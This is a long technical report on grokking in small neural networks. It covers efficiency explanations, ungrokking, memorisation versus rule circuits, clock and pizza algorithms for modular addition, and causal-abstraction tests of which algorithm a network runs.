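The delay occurs only if the generalising circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which training adjusted only the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. One table held the right answer to everything, while the other held right answers for the training set and confidently wrong ones for the test set. When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally fast, there was no delay. Both tables only store answers, so the curves can appear even when no algorithm is computing the rule.

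The account also explains why the amount of data matters so much. As Nanda and colleagues had suggested, memorising requires larger weights with every added example, while following the rule does not. If memorising is more efficient for very small datasets, there must be some size at which the two are equally efficient, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, D_crit.

They don't give a formula for it, but a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose each memorised example needs separate weights with norm s, and the rule needs norm g however many examples there are. Squared norms add up, so memorising D examples takes a norm of s√D. This equals g when

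D_crit = (g/s)².

Memorising takes smaller weights than the rule only below that size. The formula does not include α, the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues likewise predict that the threshold is the same for any nonzero strength of weight decay.

To test the claim about weight norm, researchers trained networks that could use only one of the mechanisms. To get networks that only memorised, they replaced all the answers in modular addition with random ones. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept only those whose scores came almost entirely from the rotation algorithm. At a fixed score size, the weight norm of the memorising networks rose with the amount of data, while that of the others stayed level. Results varied a lot between random starting weights. The test may also exaggerate the norm needed to memorise real sums, because random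 answers make the mirror-image shortcut useless.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides which mechanism prevails, taking data away should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained a transformer on the whole table for addition modulo 113, so that it relied on the rotation algorithm, and then continued training on a small part of the table. The network already answered every sum in that part correctly, but when the part was small enough, accuracy on the other sums collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, an effect they call ungrokking.

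Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on something else, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case of it, but the efficiency account makes more specific predictions, which turned out to be correct. Accuracy on the removed sums dropped sharply, from nearly perfect to nearly zero, once the training set fell below a certain size, and that size was almost exactly the same for every strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking in many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried. Ungrokking is their best evidence, because someone who thinks of grokking as a discovery would not expect a network to give up a correct rule that still fits all its data.

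Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient. The theory then allows either one mechanism to take over or the network to settle on a mixture that gets only some unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues looked for this mixture, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six runs clearly ended that way, including one that reached a test accuracy of 83 per cent long after it had fitted its training set. That is a small number, but the random starting weights affect both efficiencies, which makes a close match hard to arrange.

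Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 sums reached about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. If so, a network can go through several generalising circuits in turn, and an account with only one memorising circuit and one generalising circuit is incomplete.

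The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts with, not only on the task. One run that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

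### Rules and exceptions in one network

A network can memorise some answers while using a general rule for others. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 97, after replacing 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. No rule fits those roughly 1,650 sums, so the network could only memorise them. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, it learned nearly all of its training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all unseen sums correctly.

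Different neurons did the two jobs. Doshi and colleagues split each neuron's weights into waves and measured how concentrated they were on a few frequencies, with the ratio

IPR = Σ u_k⁴ / (Σ u_k²)²,

where u_k is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The ratio is high if one wave dominates and falls to 1/97 if all are equally strong. The neurons fell into two groups, one periodic and one not. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time. When they began with the least periodic, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but still did well on unseen sums. When they began with the most periodic, it did worse on unseen sums but kept the memorised wrong answers.

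Deleting the periodic neurons also reduced accuracy on the training sums with correct answers. The finished network had evidently memorised those sums less securely than the exceptions, although both were in its training set. It applied the rule to the sums that followed it and used memory mainly for the exceptions.

Strong enough weight decay almost eliminated the non-periodic neurons. Training accuracy then settled at about 65 per cent, while test accuracy stayed near 100, because the network gave the true answer to sums it had been trained to get wrong. During training, it first reached high accuracy on both sets and then suddenly lost the memorised errors, much as Nanda's transformer lost its memorised answers during cleanup. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, had a similar effect on accuracy, but it left the non-periodic neurons in place and reduced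 their output. A memorising mechanism can therefore remain in the weights after it has stopped influencing the answers.

These results help us judge the main objection to the efficiency account, that it relies on weight decay. Networks can grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that ordinary training has a similar bias towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. Dmitry calls the need for such explicit restraints a "persistent myth", and reports modular addition networks that generalised quickly without them. But Dmitry counts any rapid improvement on unseen examples as grokking, even before the network has fitted its training set, so much of that evidence does not concern delayed generalisation.

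In Doshi's network, the periodic neurons formed and the network learned the rule without weight decay, but the memorising neurons stayed. Weight decay removed the memorised errors. In Nanda's transformers, the rotation circuit apparently never formed without weight decay or some other restraint. So efficiency under weight decay is probably one of several pressures, and its importance varies between networks. This objection does not affect the second premise, which requires a memorising mechanism but no particular explanation of why it fades.

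Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically how one model can learn a rule and also memorise its exceptions. Each example in their task is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers, using fixed hidden weights. The remaining fraction ε are "facts", whose labels are set by coin toss. The learner isn't told which examples are facts, but it must memorise their labels and also apply the rule to new examples.

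A learner that can only compute a weighted sum fails at this. If its weights match the rule, it gets half the facts wrong. A more flexible learner, known as a kernel method, compares each input with every training example:

f(x) = Σ c_i K(ρ_i), with K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

Here ρ_i measures how similar the input is to training example i, and training sets the coefficients c_i. Two unrelated lists of 10,000 random numbers have a similarity of roughly 0.01 in size, so ρ² is only about 0.0001. For an example compared with itself, both are 1. The ρ² term is therefore negligible unless the learner has seen the input before, and it works like a look-up table. The ρ terms add up to an ordinary weighted sum, which can represent the rule. Farné and colleagues show that a wide class of kernels behaves in the same way when d is large, and that only the ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆ affects the trade-off. For one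 standard training method, the best ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2).

If a tenth of the labels are facts, this ratio is 1.03, so the two parts should be almost equally strong. At that ratio, the learner memorises every fact and also learns the rule as well as this method can from the same data. A larger ratio means it can't learn the rule that well without getting some facts wrong, while a smaller one lets it memorise every fact but makes the rule it learns less accurate.

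Farné and colleagues also found the trade-off with photographs, where cats and dogs were labelled by a rule and cars were labelled at random. Deeper networks, which learn their own features, largely avoided it. The mathematical model describes a learner only after training, so it cannot show what a network does before it generalises. It does show that memorising can be one term in a sum whose other term represents the rule, so it need not be an earlier stage or the work of separate neurons.

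### Circuits in between

Merrill's and Doshi's experiments suggest two distinct mechanisms. A rival view is that memorising and general circuits lie on a continuum, and that training assembles the general ones from shallow ones. If a network stores two sums in separate circuits, each circuit is reinforced by only one training example and may weaken while the network trains on others. A single circuit that handles both sums is reinforced by both examples, so training should favour it. The same reasoning favours one circuit that handles four sums over two that handle two each. Eventually, a circuit can cover more examples only by capturing some of the rule, perhaps through an approximation that works in one part of the table. On this view, the network's circuits become broader, and it never replaces one algorithm with another.

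Some of the evidence fits. The mirror-image shortcut goes beyond memorising but falls far short of the rule, and the long plateaus in Varma's runs suggest partly successful circuits. So, Lee and No (2026) provide more evidence in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. They trained small transformers on a task from genetics, in which the network reads two strings of five letters and fills in a 6 × 6 table of scores showing how well they match. They attached four random binary digits to each correct table. The network could only memorise these digits, so its accuracy on them measured memorising separately.

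When accuracy on unseen tables first began to rise, accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled the sum of the accuracies on unseen tables and on the random digits. This suggests that a partly learned rule and memorising were both contributing to the training answers. With larger datasets, the network learned the 36-number tables before the four random digits, and the digits took longer to memorise. The slower memorising agrees with Varma's claim that memorising requires a larger weight norm as data grows, although So and colleagues measured training steps instead. But with these larger datasets, the network generalised soon after it fitted the training set, so the experiment does not show that the two kinds of learning overlap in the same way when a network groks.

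The evidence supports the continuum view's claim that circuits of intermediate breadth exist, but it is much weaker for the claim that training builds the general circuit by merging narrower ones. In Merrill's networks, the neurons that computed the final answers were mostly inactive during memorisation, while the neurons that had been active faded away, which looks like replacement rather than merging. Doshi's two groups of neurons are also hard to explain as stages of a single merger, since each could work without much help from the other.

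Varma and colleagues concede part of the point. Their explanation requires that there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones, and they think this is why modular arithmetic produces such sharp jumps. In language, where a network needs spelling, grammar and arithmetic, among other things, they expect many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Kaarel and Dmitry also question whether the division into two kinds of circuit holds in larger networks. The semi-grokking runs suggest that even modular addition has some intermediate circuits.

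Even in an ordinary run, the network does more than memorise for most of the wait, as the rise in excluded loss showed for Nanda's transformer. In a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the network had fitted its training set by step 200. By about step 1,500, by their measure, the rotation algorithm was contributing more than everything else to the scores of the right answers on the training set. The measure tends to count some of the memorising as rotation, so the crossover probably came later. Test loss did not begin to fall until step 3,500.

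## What makes two algorithms different in kind

According to the third premise, the memorising mechanism and the rotation algorithm differ in kind. They do differ, since only the rotation algorithm works on unseen sums. But any two trained networks differ, if only in their weights, and nobody would call every such difference a new algorithm. The premise needs a criterion for which differences make two algorithms different in kind.

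### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) describes information-processing systems at three levels: the function they compute, the algorithm they use, and the physical parts that carry it out. A child who adds two numbers column by column, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, though they share no physical parts. A child who counts on their fingers computes the same function with a different algorithm.

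In a neural network, the function is the full list of questions and answers, and the implementation is the neurons and weights. The third premise concerns the level in between, the algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made that level central to psychology in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Timing is one kind of evidence for strong equivalence, since two systems that run the same algorithm should be slow on the same problems. A network spends the same time on every sum, but it scores the right answer further ahead of the alternatives on some sums than on others, and the pattern of those leads can serve as similar evidence.

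Whether two algorithms are strongly equivalent depends on the list of basic operations, and people can reasonably choose different lists. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another divides and keeps the remainder. A mathematician may call both Euclid's algorithm, since division is repeated subtraction, but a programmer who has to run them on 1,000,000 and 1 will not, because the subtraction version takes about a million steps and the division version takes one.

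Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation correctly groups programs by the algorithm they implement, and therefore that an algorithm cannot be defined as a class of equivalent programs. One difficulty is that a long series of trivial edits can turn one program into a clearly different one, so "differs only trivially" cannot define a class. Training a network is such a series, made up of thousands of tiny changes to its weights.

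Precise definitions exist, but each fixes in advance which details matter. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) requires equivalent algorithms to have the same states and vocabulary and to behave alike in every situation. Taken literally, this would make any two networks of different sizes different algorithms. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) treats an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps in each run, so two differently written programs can be the same algorithm. This definition is less strict, but someone still has to decide what to record.

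So the question of whether two networks run the same algorithm has no answer until someone chooses which quantities to compare. It can then have a definite answer, provided there is a way to find out which quantities a network uses.

### Swapping one quantity at a time

Causal abstraction is the most developed method for testing whether a network runs a particular algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a diagram of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones. A researcher pairs every quantity with some part of the network's internal activity, records one of those parts while the network runs on one input, and then overwrites the same part with the recorded values while the network runs on a second input. This swap tests what the part represents, whereas deleting the part would show only that it matters. Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives a predicted answer. If the network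 gives the predicted answer after every such swap, it runs the algorithm. The share of swaps in which the two answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A quantity need not correspond to particular neurons. In general, a map φ first converts the network's activity h into new coordinates, in which each quantity has its own place. The state after a swap is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with one quantity's coordinates replaced).

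For the rotation algorithm, φ only has to pick out certain directions, namely the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each frequency.

Take the five frequencies in Nanda's network again, and the sum 55 + 71, which leaves 13 modulo 113. Run the algorithm on 20 + 14 = 34, record the summed angle at frequencies 35 and 52, and put those two angles into the run on 55 + 71. Three circles now point to 13 and two point to 34. With equal weight on all five, the scores are:

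| Frequency | Angle taken from | 13 | 34 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 + 71 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 20 + 14 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 41 | 55 + 71 | 1.00 | −0.73 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 55 + 71 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 20 + 14 | −0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Total | | 1.48 | 0.81 | 4.78 |

The algorithm outputs 21, which is not the answer to either sum. It does so because 21 happens to lie close to 13 on three of the circles and close to 34 on the other two.

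A lookup table can't do this, even a perfect one with a row for each of the 12,769 sums. The only thing it computes before the answer is which row matches. If half of that information comes from the row for 55 + 71 and half from the row for 20 + 14, the table may output 13 or 34, or a tie between them, but neither row contains 21. A table can also be described as a mixture of waves, since any pattern can, but a full table uses all 56 frequencies equally. If a matching row normally scores 1, replacing the waves at two of the 56 frequencies leaves 13 with a score of 0.94 and every other answer below 0.08. This swap therefore distinguishes the perfect table from the rotation algorithm, which no test of accuracy could do because they compute the same function.

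This is a prediction about an idealised version of Nanda's network, not an experimental result. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies rather than swapping them.

Swaps also help with the toy network from Pearce and colleagues, which had to check three digits out of thirty. A network running the three-digit procedure would give the same answer if any of the other 27 digits were replaced. Early in training, replacing them presumably often changed the answer, because the network gave them large weights. As those weights shrank, fewer swaps would have changed it. By this test, the network did not run the three-digit procedure at first but gradually came to run it.

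### When every network runs every algorithm

Everything depends on how freely a researcher may choose the map φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on φ the test is worthless. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer of the network gives each input its own internal state.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it.
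- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Given these, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, because φ can carry out the algorithm's computation itself while the network supplies little more than a set of labels. If each input has its own internal state, φ can identify the input from the state and assign to it whatever quantities the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

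This would defeat the third premise. A network that has only memorised its training sums answers them all correctly and probably has a different internal state for each one. On those sums, a sufficiently flexible map could make the memorising network look like the rotation algorithm and the finished network look like a lookup table.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues had language models supply the recipient's name in sentences where one of two people hands something to the other. The algorithm they looked for has one intermediate quantity, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps gave the right result almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to succeed at the task at about training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map they found the algorithm in it at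 every stage from the start.

Their further results suggest ways to limit φ. When they tested a map on names that they hadn't used to fit it, the swaps mostly failed, because the map had overfitted, as a network does before it groks. When they allowed only linear maps, success at the swaps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. They find this second result suggestive but admit that they can't justify preferring linear maps on principle. A linear map also sometimes beat the model's own accuracy.

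*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties the choice of map to which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It also reports that nobody has found a quantity that a pretrained large language model both uses and represents non-linearly, although there are candidates in small networks. Allowing only linear maps therefore looks sensible in practice, but it is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can link unrelated features so that together they imitate the quantity a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural.

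The case for matching a network to a particular algorithm is stronger for modular addition than for most tasks. Nanda and colleagues read the directions for their map off the output weights, rather than training a map to make the network look like the rotation algorithm. The mathematics of waves determined everything else except which five frequencies to use. With so few free choices, the map itself could do little of the computation attributed to the network.

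### When several algorithms fit

Even strict tests can fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network where swaps always worked, and found 159, with some for each algorithm.

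Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not help, because none was clearly the simplest. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept multiple explanations, on the grounds that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. There is a precedent in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Another response is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out or passing several independent kinds of test.

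"Exclusive or" is an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and two answers. A description of Nanda's network has to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 inputs, which rules out far more descriptions. Méloux and colleagues' own results give some support for this, because the number of interpretations fell as they trained a network on more logical operations at once, up to four. That doesn't prove the rotation algorithm is the only one that fits.

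The third premise does not require a unique algorithm. To show that two stages of training differ, we only need one algorithm that passes a fixed test at the late stage and fails it at the early one. It doesn't matter if many others also pass at the late stage. Nor does it matter that a very vague algorithm, such as "combine the two numbers and output an answer", passes at both, because two systems can always be the same under one description and different under another.

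### The clock and the pizza

The criteria are harder to apply when two networks both generalise perfectly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like Nanda's, and others had constant attention, which weights all positions equally. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention add angles, which they call the clock algorithm, and that those with constant attention use a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

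The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points on the circle, which is the point midway between them. If the two angles are α and β, the horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

(cos α + cos β)/2 = cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2),

and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine in place of the last cosine. So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, and the lines for different sums cut the circle into slices. The network then doubles the angle to recover α + β. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. As Yip and colleagues put the contrast, the neuron layer multiplies its inputs in the clock and doubles the frequency in the pizza.

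The two algorithms give answer c the following scores at one frequency, where w converts numbers into angles:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm gives the same output for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but numbers 29 apart come close, with a factor of only 0.03 on the circle with frequency 1. On the circle with frequency 17 the factor is 0.44, so other circles can make up for a weak one. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of sums, and three circles gave it for 91.4 per cent.

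Three measurements separate the algorithms. The simplest is how well each algorithm's formula fits the network's scores. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

A second measurement, distance irrelevance, checks whether the score of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are:

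q = (average spread of that score among sums with the same a − b) / (its spread among all sums).

q is close to 0 when distance determines the score and close to 1 when distance has no influence. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Different sums are hard for the two procedures, which is the kind of evidence Pylyshyn looked for in reaction times.

The third is gradient symmetry, which compares the effects of making the same small change to the first number's embedding and to the second's. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so the effects are the same. In the clock algorithm the network multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, so the effect of changing one depends on where the other is. The similarity was 99.37 per cent for the constant-attention network and 33.36 per cent for the ordinary one.

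These are two algorithms by the definition at the start of this report, because they compute different intermediate quantities. The pizza computes a midpoint whose distance from the centre affects the result, and the clock has no such quantity. But there is no clean boundary between them. When Zhong and colleagues blended constant with ordinary attention in varying proportions, the trained networks switched from pizza to clock at a point that depended on their width. Some networks seemed to run a pizza on some circles and a clock on others. The researchers describe 0.4 as the border between typical values of q for pizzas and clocks, but use 0.6 to sort their networks.

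Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles, and among deeper ones the share was about 6 to 12 per cent. The criterion was strict. It required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so a network that used circles but mixed two frequencies in each direction would fail. Even so, the rotation algorithm may be less universal than Nanda's runs suggested.

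### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues think the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare the two to versions of breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on. One programmer may track the places still to visit with a linked list and another with a queue. Their compiled programs will look quite different, but both use the same algorithm.

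Their abstract algorithm for modular addition searches for the one answer shared by families of neighbouring answers on several circles. It does not specify how a network works out which families contain the answer, so the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of it.

They support this with evidence from individual neurons. In the first layer of clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention, nearly every neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b before it cuts off negative values. In plain networks with up to four layers, they could replace the neurons with such waves and keep full accuracy. They also trained networks on the modulus 66, which is not prime, so some frequencies split the numbers into exact families that share a remainder. All the types of network learned those frequencies more often than others. One would expect this if a network's method resembles the Chinese Remainder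 Theorem, which works with exact families.

Some of the same researchers later argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the clock and the pizza do not differ even in their intermediate quantities. They downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency, before the cut-off. If the ordinary network ran a clock, these points should lie on a circle, at the summed angle. They filled a disc instead, just as in the pizza network, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in both.

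They also proved that the clock's circle cannot occur if each neuron adds cos(wa + φ) to cos(wb + ψ) and the phases φ and ψ are either equal in every neuron or independent. If the phases are equal, the group of neurons receives only cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β, which are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the group receives the four coordinates of a and b separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The researchers found the torus in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, so they see the real division as between disc and torus.

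Zhong's measurements still need an explanation, because the two networks' scores differed enough to give distance irrelevances of 0.17 and 0.85. Both groups could be right, because they looked at different stages of the computation. Two networks can give their neurons the same kind of input and still compute differently before and after that stage. The asymmetry in the ordinary network's gradients presumably comes from its attention, the only part the constant-attention network lacks. So the same pair of networks counts as running one algorithm if the comparison covers only the input to the neurons, and two if it covers the whole path from embeddings to scores.

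The disagreement is less serious than it sounds. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if a description is an abstraction of a network, any abstraction of that description is also an abstraction of the network. A network can therefore run the pizza algorithm and McCracken's abstract algorithm at once, just as a program can be both a queue-based search and a breadth-first search.

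### The same algorithm in more neurons

In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the implementation while trying to keep the algorithm the same. They trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger corrections than others, and weight decay shrinks the output weights of those with small corrections until they hardly matter. The researchers rescaled the corrections to the first layer so that each neuron's correction had the same size but kept its direction.

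They measured how many neurons were effectively in use with

N = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

where a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. N is 256 if all the weights are the same size and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training gave an effective count of about 154, and equal corrections gave 254. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The researchers could also apply the change after a network had grokked. The circuit then spread across nearly the whole layer within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

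Whether the algorithm really stayed the same depends on the checks. Both kinds of network relied on a few leading frequencies, though the spread-out ones relied on more of them. In both, waves in a + b − c, fitted only to the training sums, were enough to classify every unseen sum correctly. The scores of an ordinary and a spread-out network were about as similar as those of two ordinary networks from different starting weights. Neither kind was a pizza, with distance irrelevances of at least 0.976. (These networks receive their two numbers side by side, so by Moisescu-Pareja's classification they are probably toruses and not clocks either.)

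The weak point is that the waves explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the ordinary networks' scores and 42 per cent in the spread-out ones, compared with 95 per cent in Nanda's transformer. Sager and colleagues note that the unexplained part of the ordinary networks' scores had little in common from one run to the next, which counts against a second shared method. But memorised examples would also produce this pattern, since each run could store them differently. The experiment shows that the waves suffice in both kinds of network, but not what else the networks compute.

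Although the networks ran the same algorithm, the difference in implementation affected how well they tolerated losing neurons and how quickly they learned a new task. Sager and colleagues removed neurons from each network, starting with the least used. They could remove 62 per cent from the ordinary networks before test accuracy dropped below 90 per cent, but only 20 per cent from the spread-out ones. When they retrained the networks to subtract, the ordinary ones needed 640 epochs and the spread-out ones 1,540, compared with 1,410 for new networks. The ordinary networks learned faster largely because they had idle neurons available.

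In Merrill's experiment, the group of neurons behind the answers shrank drastically as the network generalised. Sager's ordinary networks showed a smaller drop, from using almost all their neurons when they first fitted the training set to about 60 to 67 per cent by the time they generalised. But the networks with equal corrections also grokked, and they ended up using nearly all their neurons. A network can therefore go from memorising to generalising without its circuit shrinking, and counting neurons cannot establish that the algorithm has changed.

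### Where memorising and rotation come apart

The verdicts for the three comparisons depend on the level of description:

| Level of description | Table of memorised sums and rotation | Clock and pizza | 154 and 254 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to training sums | Same | Same | Same |
| Answers to all sums | Different | Same | Nearly the same |
| Abstract procedure (families of answers on several circles) | Different | Same | Same |
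| Intermediate quantities and steps | Different | Disputed | Same, as far as tested |
| Neurons and weights | Different | Different | Different |

A table of memorised sums differs from rotation at every level except the answers to the training sums. A complete table would agree with rotation on all sums but would still follow a different abstract procedure. The disputes about clocks and pizzas concern fine distinctions among networks that generalise, so they do not affect this contrast.

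Nobody knows whether the early network contains anything like a lookup table. It could instead be running a poor version of the rotation algorithm, with errors that happen to cancel on the training sums, and grokking could simply remove those errors. The gap between training and test accuracy does not rule this out, since linear regression shows the same gap without any change of algorithm.

The better evidence is the rise in excluded loss in Nanda's transformer. It shows that the network barely used the summed angles on the five key circles to answer training sums early in training, but relied on them almost entirely later. Different intermediate quantities came to produce the answer, which is a change of algorithm by this report's definition. The early network probably wasn't using other circles instead, because computing the summed angle of every pair on any circles would have let it do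 well on unseen sums too, and it did badly on them.

Two algorithms can differ in kind even if the network changed from one to the other gradually. During the transition, both mechanisms contribute to the scores, and there may be no first training step at which the network runs the rotation algorithm, just as no single edit turns one program into another.

The third premise is less secure for other tasks. In Merrill's parity task, the late mechanism may also be a table, with eight rows. If the early mechanism is a table of the 1,000 training strings, then both networks compare the input with stored patterns and output the answer attached to the match. At that level, they run the same algorithm with different entries. Their intermediate quantities differ, since one checks whole strings and the other checks three digits, but this is much less clearly a difference in kind than in the case of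 rotation.

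## Whether the new algorithm is learned late, and whether suddenly

The fourth premise is that the network acquired the algorithm late in training. "Late" can refer to when the new mechanism begins to form, when it starts to determine the network's answers, or when accuracy on unseen examples rises. These events can be far apart. In Nanda's transformer, the rotation circuit began forming around epoch 1,400, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000.

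### The order of events

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, timed these events in a similar transformer. They trained it 30 times on addition modulo 97, from different random starting weights, and saved a copy every 250 steps. Every run had fitted its training set by step 250. In 29 runs, test accuracy later reached 95 per cent, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Mehendale and Chopra aligned these runs at the step where each reached 95 per cent.

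Two of Nanda's progress measures track the rotation mechanism. Restricted loss falls as the mechanism forms, and excluded loss rises as it comes to control the network's answers. Restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before. The mechanism was therefore half built more than 900 steps before it was halfway to controlling the answers.

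The networks must have started learning the algorithm even earlier. Three thousand steps before the 95 per cent mark, they got only 16 per cent of unseen sums right, but their restricted loss averaged 2.09, compared with the 4.57 they would have scored by giving all 97 answers the same probability. The early phase pattern in Swaroop's networks and the early crossover in Varma's run also suggest an early start. For modular addition, the fourth premise is wrong about when the network starts to learn the algorithm, but roughly right about when the algorithm takes over.

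### Steady change and sudden scores

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose the right answer's lead over its best rival, averaged over all unseen sums, rises steadily from −10 to +10 over 10,000 steps. Suppose also that the leads on individual sums are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy, the share of sums with a positive lead, is then 2 per cent when the average lead reaches −2 and 98 per cent when it reaches +2, 2,000 steps later. Accuracy barely changes during the other 8,000 steps, although the average lead grows at the same rate throughout. With half the standard deviation, the same rise in accuracy would take 1,000 steps.

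The same threshold can make a network seem to simplify when it hasn't. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a two-layer network without attention, and counted how many of the 128 independent patterns in its first layer they had to keep to preserve its accuracy. Soon after the network generalised, that number fell from 110 to 65. But keeping the output scores within 10 per cent of their original values took about 122 patterns both before and after. The highest score's lead over the next had grown more than fourfold, so deletions that distorted the scores no longer changed which answer scored highest.

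A threshold can't be the whole explanation, because test loss has no threshold and also stays bad for most of the delay. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) identified another cause in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They used the parity task that Merrill later studied, in which the answer is the product of a few hidden digits in a long string of +1s and −1s. They gave the network new random strings at every step, so it had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Error and loss still stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply.

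The first adjustments in training already differ slightly between the three hidden digits and the other 47, and training amplifies this signal. The largest change in any weight since the start, which Barak and colleagues used as a progress measure, grew gradually while error stayed flat. The results don't fit a random search, which would show no progress until it hit the right one of the 19,600 possible combinations. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Runs that shared their starting weights but received different examples also finished at similar times.

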